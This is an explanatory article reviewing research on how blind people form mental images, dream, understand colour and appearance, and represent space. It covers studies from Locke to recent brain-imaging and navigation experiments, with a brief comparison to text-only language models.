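People can also lose particular images without losing the ability to form them. Jacques Lusseyran, later a member of the French Resistance, lost his sight just before he turned eight and soon forgot his parents' faces. Yet within months he had a kind of inner screen on which names, figures and objects appeared in colour. Sabriye Tenberken, who founded schools for blind children in Tibet, could see until she was 12 and still had vivid colour images after 20 years of blindness. On a visit to a Tibetan salt lake she pictured turquoise water and a shimmering white beach,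 then learned that she was facing grey rocks.

Both Lusseyran and Tenberken had synaesthesia, in which letters, numbers or sounds automatically trigger colours, and this may have helped to preserve their colour imagery. In 2004 the neuroscientists Megan Steven and Colin Blakemore described six late-blind people with synaesthesia and concluded that the condition can persist for many years with little or no further visual experience. But all these people were unusual, and their experience of colour may be a poor guide to that of other blind people.

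### Testing imagery in the laboratory

Experiments depend less on who chooses to write a memoir or a letter. *Visuo-spatial imagery in dreams of congenitally and early blind* (Ilic, Bertani and colleagues, 2023) reviews 41 studies. In one of them, 27 sighted, ten late-blind and ten early-blind people had to recognise patterns, and all three groups did about equally well. All the sighted people and nine of the late-blind people said they used a visual strategy, but only one of the early-blind people did. The other nine early-blind people kept track of each filled square by its row and column. Most of the late-blind people therefore still thought in a way they called visual, although the task did not require it. In another study in the review, late-blind people did worse than sighted people on a visual imagery task.

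In 1985, the psychologist Mark Hollins looked for a gradual change in imagery after people lose their sight. He described which squares were filled in a flat grid, or which cubes were filled in a solid one, and asked people what object they formed. *From Touch to Mental Imagery* (Uboldi, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2025) cites Hollins to show that late-blind people can form images with visual characteristics. But he also found that people who had spent more of their lives blind did relatively worse with the flat pictures than with the solid objects. This suggests that imagery slowly becomes less like a picture and more like something explored by hand, although Hollins compared different people and did not follow anyone over the years.

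### Dreams after losing sight

Dreams are another way to study lasting imagery, because people do not usually choose what to dream about. In 1975 the psychologist Donald Kirtley reviewed earlier surveys and interviews and concluded that people who go blind before age five rarely see in their dreams. Those who go blind between five and seven may or may not, and most who go blind after seven still do at least sometimes, though the images often fade.

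*The Dreams of Blind Men and Women* (Hurovitz, Dunn and colleagues, 1999) covers 372 dreams that 15 blind adults recorded on tape over two months. The researchers searched the transcripts for words such as "see", "hear" and "smell", then read each word in context. The results varied widely among seven participants who had lost some or all of their sight after birth.

| Age at loss of sight | Years since | Remaining sight | Visual references, out of all references to the senses |
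|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 47 | None | 0 of 4 |
| 4 | 20 | None | 2 of 5 |
| 7 | 43 | Some | 10 of 19 |
| 8 | 19 | None | 19 of 23 |
| 12 | 46 | None | 0 of 13 |
| 28 | 17 | None | 3 of 34 |
| 63 | 10 | Some | 17 of 19 |

The man who could see until he was 28 had far fewer visual references than the woman who went blind at eight, although they had been blind for about the same time. Neither age at loss of sight nor years of blindness explains this, so people seem to differ in their dreams as much as Hull and Torey differed when awake. The man who went blind at four is an exception to Kirtley's rule, since he dreamed of seeing rocks clearly from a boat. But some of these people mentioned the senses so rarely that one more dream could change the results.

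In 2014 Meaidi, Jennum and colleagues used a more direct method in *The sensory construction of dreams and nightmare frequency*. For four weeks, 11 people born blind, 14 late-blind people and 25 sighted people answered questions every morning about what they had seen, heard and felt in their dreams. According to National Geographic, all the sighted people reported seeing something in at least one dream, and nobody who had been totally blind from birth did. Late-blind people who had gone longer without sight had shorter, less clear and less colourful visual impressions.

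This is the best evidence that images fade without new input, but it also compares different people. Those who had been blind longest may have lost their sight youngest, and so had fewer visual memories to begin with. Ilic and colleagues report that some late-blind people see in their dreams people and objects they encountered only after going blind. They can apparently still put together new images, as Torey did with his wife's face.

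### Do people born blind see in their dreams?

Most studies have found no visual images in the dreams of people born totally blind, but Kang, Bertani and colleagues (2023) reported some in *Mental Imagery in Dreams of Congenitally Blind People*. They searched 180 dreams from seven such people, and 981 from sighted people, for words connected with the senses, leaving out metaphors and remarks about other people's sensations.

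| Type of word | Dreams of people born blind | Dreams of sighted people |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 4.4% | 20.2% |
| Beauty or ugliness | 2.8% | 8.8% |
| Light and dark | 7.7% | 11.3% |
| Size | 19.3% | 18.8% |
| Hearing | 37.0% | 12.3% |
| Touch | 29.8% | 8.6% |
| Taste and smell | 12.7% | 1.3% |

People born blind used colour words, but much less often than sighted people did. The difference for light and dark was not statistically significant. However, these words do not have to describe something seen, since a person can feel the sun, know from the hour that it is dark, and judge size by touch. The analysis also treated every dream as independent, although one man supplied 61 of the 180 dreams.

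The two research teams seem to have studied largely the same dreams. Six of Kang's seven dreamers match, in age, occupation and number of dreams, the six people in Hurovitz's study who were totally blind from birth. These six account for 161 of the 180 dreams in Kang's study. Hurovitz and colleagues had found no visual references in the dreams of four of them. They found only four in the dreams of the other two, and judged all four to be figures of speech. One man dreamed of going to "see" his first grandchild, and a woman dreamed that Thomas Jefferson took her to "see" his plants, after saying he did not mind that she and her husband couldn't see. So the teams disagree mainly about how to interpret the dreamers' words.

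Kang's seventh dreamer was an 18-year-old student whom a researcher interviewed in the late 1940s. She had dreamed of a white tablecloth and said she had "a real visual impression of white", with no darkness in it. She also said that she had no idea of light and dark when awake, and that the impression might just be her own conception of white. Unlike someone who has never seen, a late-blind person can compare such an impression with seeing, which makes late-blind people's reports of visual dreams easier to trust.

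Kerr and Domhoff (2004), in *Do the Blind Literally "See" in Their Dreams?*, had already explained how visual language can mislead. Blind people talk about "watching TV" because everyone does. They may include stars in an imagined night scene because they have learned that stars are small points in the sky, and call the image visual because no other sense fits. They may also say they "visualize" a room when they are aware of its layout without walking around it.

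Kerr and Domhoff were replying to a 2003 claim by Helder Bértolo and colleagues that people born blind have visual dreams. Bértolo's team found that these people could draw scenes from their dreams about as well as sighted people with their eyes closed. Kerr and Domhoff pointed out that touch also gives information about edges, surfaces and depth, so a good drawing need not come from a visual image. Bértolo's team also found that when people born blind reported visual content, a brain rhythm called alpha was weaker over their visual cortex, as happens when sighted people picture something. But in blind people, the visual cortex also processes touch and sound. Kang and colleagues accept that non-visual spatial images or figures of speech could explain their own results.

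### Memories of one's own life

Damage to the visual areas of the brain can cause amnesia for whole events, and people with aphantasia recall their lives in less detail. Blindness that originates in the eyes seems to have a much smaller effect on autobiographical memory. *Missing images* (McCormick and Lange, 2025) found only seven studies of the subject. It reports that in five studies blind people needed more prompting to recall a specific event, whether the cue was a word, a sound or a smell. (The count is approximate, because one of the five is not among the original seven.) But most studies found no difference in how detailed the memories were or how strongly people relived them.

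Blind people also tended to report more sounds. In one of the studies, Eardley and Pring (2006) gave cue words to 16 blind and 16 sighted people and found that non-visual imagery helped both groups produce memories. The review also included a 20-year-old man, blind after a premature birth, who recalled his past with unusual accuracy and relived its sounds and textures.

McCormick and Lange conclude that vivid memory depends more on being able to construct a scene in the mind than on having seen it. The studies are too small to rule out a modest loss of detail, since a comparison of 16 people with 16 others can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. They also mix people born blind with people who lost their sight later, and people who are totally blind with people who have some vision. People born blind have no visual memories to lose, so including them can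 hide any fading in the others. To measure fading, researchers would have to ask late-blind people about events from before they lost their sight, then ask them again years later.

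## People born blind: what they know about colour and appearance

A late-blind person who thinks of a ripe tomato can draw on memories of red, but someone blind from birth has none. Some early philosophers concluded that people born blind could have no idea of colour. In 1690 John Locke told a story about a studious blind man who announced that he finally understood scarlet, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke accepted that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow, but thought that the person might take "yellow" to mean the flower's texture. David Hume wrote in 1748 that the blind can form no notion of colours. Both were empiricists, who held that all ideas come ultimately from experience, so a person who lacks a sense should also lack the ideas that depend on it.

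The strong embodied view makes a similar prediction about colour, which people cannot hear or feel. A blind person can, however, learn shape and size by touch, so Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, call these properties "remappable".

### A child who looked with her hands

The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman spent several years studying a blind girl called Kelli, and described her in their 1985 book *Language and Experience*. Sighted children in blindfolds tilted their faces towards the ceiling when told to "look up". Kelli kept her head still and raised her hands. When told to touch something but not look at it, she only tapped it. When then told she could look, she explored it with her fingers. So she had given "look" and "touch" distinct and consistent meanings.

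Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) mention in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* that at four Kelli also understood that only eyes can detect colour. She could say that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green. Kelli was only one child, but blind adults also understand words about seeing and light well. Like sighted adults, they judge that staring is longer and more intense than peeking, and that a flash is brighter than a glow.

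### Which colours are alike?

In 1978 Gloria Marmor, a researcher at Princeton, found that people born blind judge the similarity of colours much as sighted people do. She used 36 cards, each bearing a pair of colour words such as "green" and "gold". The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision* explains that people ranked the pairs by how similar the colours were. Nine colours make 36 pairs, so the rankings can be turned into a map with similar colours close together. For sighted people the map is roughly a circle that runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, and people born blind produced much the same circle. If they had learned colour words only as labels for particular objects, they would have little idea which colours resemble one another.

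Later studies have also found agreement between blind and sighted people, but with more variation among blind people. *Consensus Paper* (Banks, Borghi and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 12 people born blind rated colours on emotional scales. Their ratings were similar to sighted people's on many of the scales, though individuals differed a great deal. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that early-blind people also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

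### Sorting fruit and animals

People can know a thing's colour without using it when they think about that thing. In 2007 Andrew Connolly, Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill asked blind and sighted people to judge how similar everyday things were, including fruit and vegetables. The two groups' judgements were very close, with a correlation above 0.88. Most of the blind participants could name the usual colours of fruit and vegetables. But colour influenced how sighted people grouped these foods, and it did not influence how blind people grouped them, even those who knew that bananas are yellow.

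This could mean that knowledge of colour gained without sight is poorly connected to the rest of a concept, or that blind people know the colours well but have no reason to group things by colour, since they never pick out a tomato by its redness. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Kim, Elli and Bedny tested what people know about the appearance of animals, many of which are hard to learn about by touch. They gave 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the cards by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put the two in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' counts.

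| Measure | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the blind and sighted groups | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Average correlation of a sighted person with the sighted group | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Average correlation of a blind person with the sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| How consistently sighted people described their piles | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The last row shows the chance that two descriptions picked at random use the same word. For example, if six people call the polar bear's pile "white" and four call it "pale", the chance is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or 0.47. By this measure, colour was much easier for sighted people to put into words than anything else. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people tell them, they should have done best on colour, but they did worst on it.

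Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Their answers support this. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, whereas nearly all the sighted participants said skin. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, but 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Inference sometimes gave more accurate answers than sight. Over half of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, while three-quarters of the sighted said skin, because the scales are too fine to see easily.

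Inference doesn't work well for colour, because related animals often have different colours and unrelated ones, such as polar bears, swans and sheep, can have the same colour. But the poor results on colour may have other causes. Locke thought a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description but not its colour, because touch had already taught the person what shapes are. Kim and colleagues could not rule out this explanation. Sighted people may also find colours easy to describe but seldom mention them. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied to the study in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, arguing that sighted people's language is little help in learning typical animal colours. In that case, blind people may rely on descriptions more than Kim and colleagues think, and do badly on colour because the descriptions leave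 it out.

### Why two lemons match and two cars may not

In 2021 Kim, Marina Bedny and two colleagues tested whether blind people understand why things have the colours they do. They first asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to name the colours of common objects. The blind participants agreed with one another much less than the sighted ones did, and only about half of them said bananas are yellow.

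The participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that two examples of a thing, picked at random, would be the same colour. Both groups gave high ratings to natural things such as lemons and to objects whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, and low ratings to things like cars. Blind people were somewhat less sure than sighted people that natural things of the same kind share a colour. But when the researchers described invented objects, whose colours nobody could have memorised, the two groups' ratings were nearly identical.

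Both groups could also explain why things have the colours they do. One participant attributed the white of wedding dresses to tradition and the association of white with purity. The blind participants were less likely than the sighted participants to know arbitrary facts about colour, but they understood how colour works about as well. This is almost the reverse of a common intuition that Bedny describes in a summary by the National Eye Institute (2021). The intuition, which dates back to Locke, is that blind people can learn arbitrary facts about colour but not understand it in depth.

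### How language could carry the knowledge

Language is the most likely source of this understanding. Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, cite evidence that blind children hear much the same language as sighted children, including highly visual words. Blind people could learn some facts by being told them. Most know that American school buses are yellow, for example, which they could hardly have worked out for themselves. They could also learn which words often occur together, such as "yellow", "ripe" and "banana", and infer other facts from what they have been told about how things grow or what people use them for.

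In 2025, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. They asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. In each pair, many colours would help one object do its job, by entertaining a child or marking a flavour, but would not help the other.

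Blind and sighted people both gave more colours to objects that benefit from them. Blind people's estimates correlated on average at 0.59 with those of a sighted group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. To explain their answers, a sighted person said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, whereas a blind person said that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

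Language models trained only on text offer another test because they have no senses. Hauptman and colleagues put the same questions to a text-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and its estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. Text therefore contains a good deal of information about how colourful things are. But some sensory and motor information seems harder to get from text. In a broader 2025 comparison, Xu and colleagues found that models' ratings of words matched human ratings well on non-sensory features and less well on sensory and motor ones.

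In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 newer language models on abstract words such as "justice". When the models rated words on dimensions the researchers named, including sensory ones, the best agreed with people almost as closely as people agreed with each other, with a correlation only about 0.1 lower. When asked to list whatever came to mind, no model had a correlation above 0.38 with human answers, compared with more than 0.9 between groups of people. This resembles Connolly's finding that blind people knew about colour but did not use it unprompted. The comparison is loose because the models mainly left out emotions and inner states, which blind people have. Models also learn from far more language than anyone could hear in a lifetime, so they are better evidence of what language contains than of how a blind child learns from it.

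### Touch, gesture and memory

Blind people may also use touch to make up for some of what they cannot learn by sight. Speed and colleagues asked 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate, from 0 to 5, how much people experience each of 100 things through each sense. The blind group gave higher ratings for touch, averaging 3.35, compared with 2.74 for the sighted group. This held for musical instruments, food, fabrics and things with a smell, but not for animals, which people seldom handle. McCormick and Lange also note in their review that blind people have less vivid mental images of things they cannot touch, such as wild animals.

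Gestures show a similar divide. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) gave 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers six seconds to convey a word without speaking. The two groups were about equally likely to gesture for things people handle, such as a spoon. Blind people produced fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for large things such as a bridge. They were also less likely to trace an outline in the air or imitate an animal with their body.

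Gesture is a visual medium, though, so someone who has never seen another person mime a lion may know a lot about lions but not how to act one out. When the participants listed features of the same things in words, the groups' answers had much more in common than their gestures did. The remaining differences were mostly in fine detail, especially for animals, so the groups' concepts probably differ less than their gestures suggest.

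Dutriaux and Bottini wondered whether "see" involves the hands for blind people, as "look" did for Kelli. They had 25 early-blind and 25 sighted Italians memorise phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar", sometimes with their hands on the table and sometimes behind their back. Participants then heard each verb and tried to recall the object. Both groups remembered action phrases less well if they had learned them with their hands behind their back. This fits the idea that people partly simulate an action to remember it, and that the awkward posture interferes with the simulation.

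If blind people understand seeing as exploring by hand, the posture should have impaired their memory for vision phrases too. Instead, it nearly doubled their odds of recalling the object, and it made no reliable difference to sighted people. Dutriaux and Bottini still see this as evidence that the motor system contributes to what vision verbs mean for blind people. The posture did affect the two groups differently, but the effect was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They also report that blind people whose memory for actions got worse tended to improve more on vision phrases the larger that loss was (r = −0.34, p = 0.047). That p value appears to come from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.10. The result needs to be replicated before it can be strong evidence.

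*Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (Toro-Hernández, Lagos and Chaigneau, 2026), a study of how people search their memory, gives even weaker evidence. It uses recordings from 2013, when Alessandro Lenci and colleagues had 22 blind and 26 sighted Italians describe words aloud for a minute each. For concrete things, blind people mentioned fewer perceptual features than sighted people did and said more about the setting. For "pencil", they might mention paper instead of a cylindrical shape. Toro-Hernández and colleagues re-analysed the recordings to measure how unpredictably people moved from one feature to the next. They report that sighted people were less predictable on abstract words than on concrete ones, and that blind people showed no such difference.

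However, their measure, as described, can hardly detect unpredictability. It counts a jump in meaning as large if it is at least as big as the median jump in the same list, so about half the jumps in any list count as large, however the person searched. A list with four jumps of different sizes always scores 1, and a list with three always scores 0.92. The score therefore depends mainly on how many features someone mentioned.

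### Two kinds of colour knowledge in the brain

Brain scans suggest why blind and sighted people can agree about colours yet use them differently. In 2020 Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues scanned blind and sighted people to look for brain regions that respond in similar ways to the names of things with similar colours, such as a strawberry and a tomato. They found one in both groups, in the upper part of the anterior temporal lobe, near the area that shrinks in semantic dementia. A region of visual cortex that is active when people see colours also responded this way, but only in sighted people. Roberto Bottini and colleagues reported a similar difference in visual cortex the same year.

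Wang and Bi's team proposed that people have two kinds of knowledge about how things look. One comes from the senses, and the brain stores it in or near the regions used for perception. The other comes from language and reasoning, and depends on the anterior temporal lobe. Sighted people have both kinds of knowledge about colour, while people born blind have only the second. *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, a 2018 study by Striem-Amit and colleagues, found that the anterior temporal lobe also supports blind people's knowledge of things they cannot perceive with any sense, such as a rainbow.

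The two kinds may not be fully separate. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* (2025) concludes that the visual cortex needs a connection with the brain's language system to represent what people know about objects. Yet Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024) found knowledge of objects' colours in monkeys, which have no developed language system (*Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*). Seeing may therefore be enough to create such knowledge, even if human brains normally combine it with words.

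Bedny and Saxe (2012) point out in *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* that the visual cortex of people blind from early life is used for other functions, including language. This may be part of why it does not sort things by colour. Blind people's knowledge of colour does not depend on a region that represents colours as sighted people see them. In Ostarek and Bottini's terms, visual simulation is not strictly necessary for knowing about colours, though it may still be functionally relevant in people who can see.

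### Knowing about red and knowing what it looks like

Locke and Hume may still have been right that people born blind cannot know what red looks like. A person can lack that knowledge and still know that red is close to orange, that stop signs are red and that red often signals danger. The philosopher Frank Jackson illustrated this distinction in 1982 with an imaginary scientist, Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something. Philosophers disagree whether it is a new fact, a new ability, or a new way of grasping a fact she already knew.

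The experiments with blind people cannot settle that dispute, because they test knowledge that people can express in words or by sorting cards, and correct answers do not show what someone has experienced. For example, Banks and colleagues describe a study in which colour-blind men linked colours to emotions much as other men did, even when looking at patches of colour that the two groups saw differently.

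Earlier studies had asked how much "you" experience a thing by seeing it. Speed and colleagues assumed that blind participants would answer zero every time, so they asked how much "people" do. The blind group's average rating for vision was 4.09 out of 5, not reliably different from the sighted group's 4.36. The blind participants knew how much other people rely on sight, though they had little or no experience of it themselves. A blind and a sighted person who both think that tomatoes are red can be thinking about the same colour, but only the sighted person can think of it as it looks.

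## Blind people's knowledge of space

Blindness should affect knowledge of space less than knowledge of what colours look like, which people can get only by sight. They can also learn where things are by walking, touching and listening. Sight still has an advantage, because a sighted person can take in a whole room at a glance, while a blind person has to explore it bit by bit. The psychoanalyst Selma Fraiberg, who observed blind infants, concluded that they live in a "spatial void" because nothing prompts them to explore beyond their reach.

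### Kelli finds new routes

In 1981 Barbara Landau, Henry Gleitman and Elizabeth Spelke reported an experiment that seemed to contradict Fraiberg. They tested Kelli, the girl who "looked" with her hands. She was born three months early and soon lost her sight to an eye disease that affects premature babies. At two years and seven months, she and her mother came to an unfamiliar 8-by-10-foot playroom. An experimenter walked Kelli from her mother to some pillows and back twice, then did the same for a table and for a basket of toys. Kelli then had to find her own way between the table, the basket and the pillows, along routes she had never walked.

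In *Spatial knowledge in a young blind child* (Landau, Spelke and Gleitman, 1984), the child's first steps turned her towards the target in 11 of 12 trials. In eight trials, she ended up within a 40-degree segment that contained the target. The paper puts the chance of doing so by luck in any one trial at 11%, or 40 degrees out of 360. If she started each trial beside a wall, which rules out about half of all directions, the chance would be nearer 22%. At that rate, eight or more successes in 12 trials would still occur by luck only about once in 800 experiments.

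Seven of the eight experiments in their series tested Kelli:

| Task | Kelli's age | Trials that ended within the 40-degree segment |
|---|---|---|
| New routes between objects | 2 years 7 months | 8 of 12 |
| The same task, after the whole layout was turned by 90 degrees | 2 years 10 months | 4 of 8 |
| Walking to where a voice had just called | 3 years 1 month | 8 of 12 |
| New routes between places, two of them unmarked | 3 years 7 months | 7 of 12 |
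| Finding an object without having walked to it before | 4 years | 2 of 12 |
| New routes, with an experimenter who did not know the right answer | 4 years 5 months | 8 of 8 |
| Finding a basket with a map she could feel | About 4½ years | 10 of 13 |

Several of these tests ruled out other explanations. When the researchers turned the layout, Kelli went to an object's old position only once in eight trials, so she was not following a smell or the hum of a camera. Without a training walk she was lost and kept asking for help, so echoes from the objects were not guiding her. She often strayed from a straight line, but she also did so when walking towards a voice. In the remaining experiment, five sighted children aged about three wore blacked-out goggles and averaged 7.4 successes in 12 trials, close to Kelli's eight.

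### The geometry of a shortcut

To find a new route, Kelli had to combine two paths she knew. Suppose the table was 5 feet from her mother and the basket 8 feet, with an angle of 60 degrees between the two paths. The law of cosines gives the distance from the table to the basket:

distance² = 5² + 8² − 2 × 5 × 8 × cos 60° = 25 + 64 − 40 = 49

The new path is therefore 7 feet long. By the same law, the angle at the table between the path back to the child's mother and the path to the basket has a cosine of (5² + 7² − 8²) / (2 × 5 × 7), or about 0.14, so the angle is about 82 degrees. A child who has just walked from her mother to the table is facing away from her mother, so she must turn 180 − 82 = 98 degrees and walk 7 feet to reach the basket.

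Kelli needed the same information that a trigonometric calculation would use, although she was not doing trigonometry. To set off in the right direction, she had to have some idea of how far she had walked earlier. If the basket had been only 3 feet from her mother, at the same angle, the correct turn at the table would have been about 143 degrees.

The psychologist Jean Piaget argued that young children represent only features such as whether things are connected or enclosed, not angles or distances. Kelli's routes are hard to explain if he was right. Ken Cheng and Randy Gallistel suggested that she might have used affine geometry, which preserves parallel lines but not lengths or angles. Landau and colleagues replied that this explanation treats each object as a cluster of points, but Kelli could also find places with no object in them. Her sense of distance was rough, however. When she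 had to decide for herself where to stop, she misjudged the distance by 27% on average, and once she walked 8.5 feet instead of 5.

### Was Kelli exceptional?

Other researchers have found that blind children tend to lag behind sighted children on spatial tasks. Bigelow (1996), in *Blind and Sighted Children's Spatial Knowledge of Their Home Environments*, asked school-age children which of three places at home was closest to a given spot, first by the route they would walk and then in a straight line. Totally blind children took longer to master these judgements than sighted or partly sighted children. *Langage spatial chez les enfants aveugles*, a study of blind children's spatial language, cites several reports of such delays and treats the children Landau studied as exceptional.

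Landau and colleagues doubted that Kelli was unusual, because she scored in the lowest quarter of a group of 86 blind children on some measures of language. But a child can be slow with language and good at finding her way. They had a better reply to Fraiberg, who had relied on blind babies' lateness in reaching for things they hear. Sighted babies are also late to reach for things they can hear but not see, so late reaching does not show that a baby has no idea of space.

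Kelli's results are good evidence that a child with almost no visual experience can learn the layout of a small room and work out new routes through it, although results from one child cannot show what is typical of blind children.

### Rotating shapes and scanning layouts

Blind adults can also manipulate spatial layouts in their minds. In 1976 Gloria Marmor and Larry Zaback tested mental rotation by touch. Early-blind, late-blind and blindfolded sighted people felt two shapes, one of them rotated, and judged whether the shapes were the same or mirror images. All three groups took longer when the difference in angle was larger, as if they were turning one shape in their minds. The early-blind group was slower and made more mistakes.

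Nancy Kerr reported a similar result for mental scanning in 1983. Sighted people and people born blind learned the positions of objects on a board, then imagined moving from one object to another. Both groups took longer when the objects were farther apart, and the blind group was slower overall. One objection to scanning experiments is that people know longer journeys take more time and may delay their answers to match.

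*Loss of form vision impairs spatial imagery* (Occelli, Lin and colleagues, 2014) describes conflicting results from later studies. In one study, blind and sighted people learned maps by touch and were equally good at judging directions from imagined positions. In others, people born blind were worse than sighted people at remembering squares and pathways in a grid. They coped well when they could combine two patterns into one, but had trouble keeping two patterns separate. They did as well as sighted people when they relied on words instead of a spatial image.

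Spatial knowledge can also affect how blind people respond to words. In *Chinese Children with Congenital and Acquired Blindness Represent Concrete Concepts*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave 132 blind children pairs of words to judge as related or unrelated. Some pairs matched the real positions of the objects, with "airplane" above "runway", and others reversed them. The arrangement affected the children's accuracy, and children born blind did not differ from those who had lost their sight later, at an average age of three. Shen and colleagues concluded that the children had learned the positions through touch. That seems unlikely for an airplane above a runway, which the children could have learned about from language. The usual order of the two words in speech might also explain the effect.

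### Routes and maps

A person can remember that the kitchen is on the left as they come in, or that it is at the north end of the house. Psychologists call the first kind of knowledge egocentric, meaning centred on one's own body, and the second allocentric, or map-like. Someone can follow a familiar route with egocentric knowledge alone, but planning a detour usually requires allocentric knowledge.

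Blind people differ from sighted people more often in map-like knowledge. *Neural substrates of spatial processing and navigation in blindness* (Bleau, Paré and colleagues, 2022) reports that blind people often prefer to think in routes and make more errors with maps. Early experience of sight may matter. *Study of congenital, acquired blindness reveals new understanding* (Medical Xpress, 2013) describes University of Bath research in which people born blind used a different frame of reference from people who had lost their sight later.

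Sigismondi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Altered grid-like coding in early blind people*, led 19 early-blind people and 17 blindfolded sighted people along 16 paths on half a tennis court. At two points on each path, participants estimated the distance and direction back to the start. The early-blind group was less accurate than the sighted group by about 0.7 standard deviations (p = 0.04). Early-blind participants also reported relying more on routes in daily life, though they were as confident about finding their way as sighted participants.

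Bleau and colleagues suggest that blind people often lack spatial information, not the ability to use it. They cite studies in which early-blind people, using devices that turn camera images into sound or touch, avoided obstacles at least as well as blindfolded sighted people. In *Hippocampal Subfield Volumetry and Navigation in Congenital Blindness* (Chebat, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), people learned to use a device that turns camera images into patterns of mild electrical stimulation on the tongue. People born blind avoided 33% of obstacles in training and 54% in the final test, while blindfolded sighted people improved from 45% to 60%. The amount of improvement did not differ significantly between the groups. However, avoiding a box in a corridor takes mainly egocentric knowledge, so these results do not show that better information would remove the difference in map-like knowledge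 between blind and sighted people.

Vercillo, Burr and Gori (2016), in *Early visual deprivation severely compromises the auditory sense of space*, asked children aged 9 to 14 to judge whether the second of three sounds came from nearer the first or the third, a task called spatial bisection. Children born blind were much worse at this than sighted children, but just as good at a similar task about the timing of sounds. Both groups heard the same sounds, so a lack of information does not easily explain this result either. Sight may instead help children learn to compare the positions of things they hear. Yet in other experiments blind people are better than sighted people at locating single sounds to the left or right.

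### What brain scans show

Bleau and colleagues combined 31 brain-imaging studies of 263 early-blind, 50 late-blind and 232 sighted people. When early-blind and sighted people located sounds, felt moving patterns or did other spatial tasks without sight, they used many of the same areas in the parietal and frontal lobes. The early-blind group also used parts of the visual cortex. There were too few studies of late-blind people to analyse separately.

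The evidence on navigation is weaker, because only nine studies covered it and the researchers had to use a more lenient statistical threshold. Activity in the two groups overlapped only in a patch of parietal cortex of 144 cubic millimetres, about the size of a 5-millimetre cube. The paper's abstract lists the hippocampus and neighbouring areas among those that both groups used, but the detailed results show activity there only in the blind group. *Activation of human visual area V6 during egocentric navigation* (Aggius-Vella, Chebat and colleagues, 2023) reports that V6, a visual area active when people navigate by sight, also responds when people with no visual experience navigate by sound.

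Studies disagree about whether the hippocampus is smaller or larger in blind people. In 2007 Chebat, Chen and colleagues found that the back of the right hippocampus was smaller in early-blind people, though the hippocampus as a whole was not. Fortin, Voss and colleagues (2008) reported in *Wayfinding in the blind* that the hippocampus was about 8% larger in 19 blind people than in 19 sighted people. Their blind participants were also better at learning routes through a maze. The 2026 study by Chebat and colleagues found a smaller hippocampus in 12 people born blind than in 21 sighted people, even after allowing for brain size. With such small groups, the differences may depend on who took part and how the researchers measured the hippocampus. Size is also a poor guide to ability here, since the blind people in the 2026 study learned to avoid obstacles about as well as the sighted people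 did.

Sigismondi and colleagues looked for a difference in how the brain maps space. They studied the entorhinal cortex, most of which Molaison lost in his operation. It contains grid cells, each of which becomes active at many points as an animal moves around, arranged like the centres of the cells in a honeycomb. Scans cannot pick out single grid cells, but they should show activity in the region rising and falling with the direction of travel, with a peak every 60 degrees. *Grid-like Processing of Imagined Navigation* (Horner, Bisby and colleagues, 2016) had reported this pattern in people who only imagined moving.

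In the study by Sigismondi and colleagues, 19 early-blind and 19 sighted people imagined walking across a clock face from one number to another, then said whether a third number was to their left or right. The blind group answered correctly 92% of the time and the sighted group 95%. The sighted group showed the 60-degree pattern, but only in the left entorhinal cortex. The blind group showed peaks every 90 degrees, as a square grid would produce, and this pattern was reliably stronger than in the sighted group. The researchers suggest that blind people relied more on the clock's main axes, from 12 to 6 and from 9 to 3.

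Other researchers have seen the 90-degree pattern in sighted people exploring virtual environments, so blindness is not the only possible cause. The strength of the 60-degree pattern did not differ reliably between the blind and sighted groups. Neither pattern was clearly related to how well people did on the tennis court. The brain may map space somewhat differently after early blindness, but it is unclear whether this affects how well people find their way.

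### Losing sight after childhood

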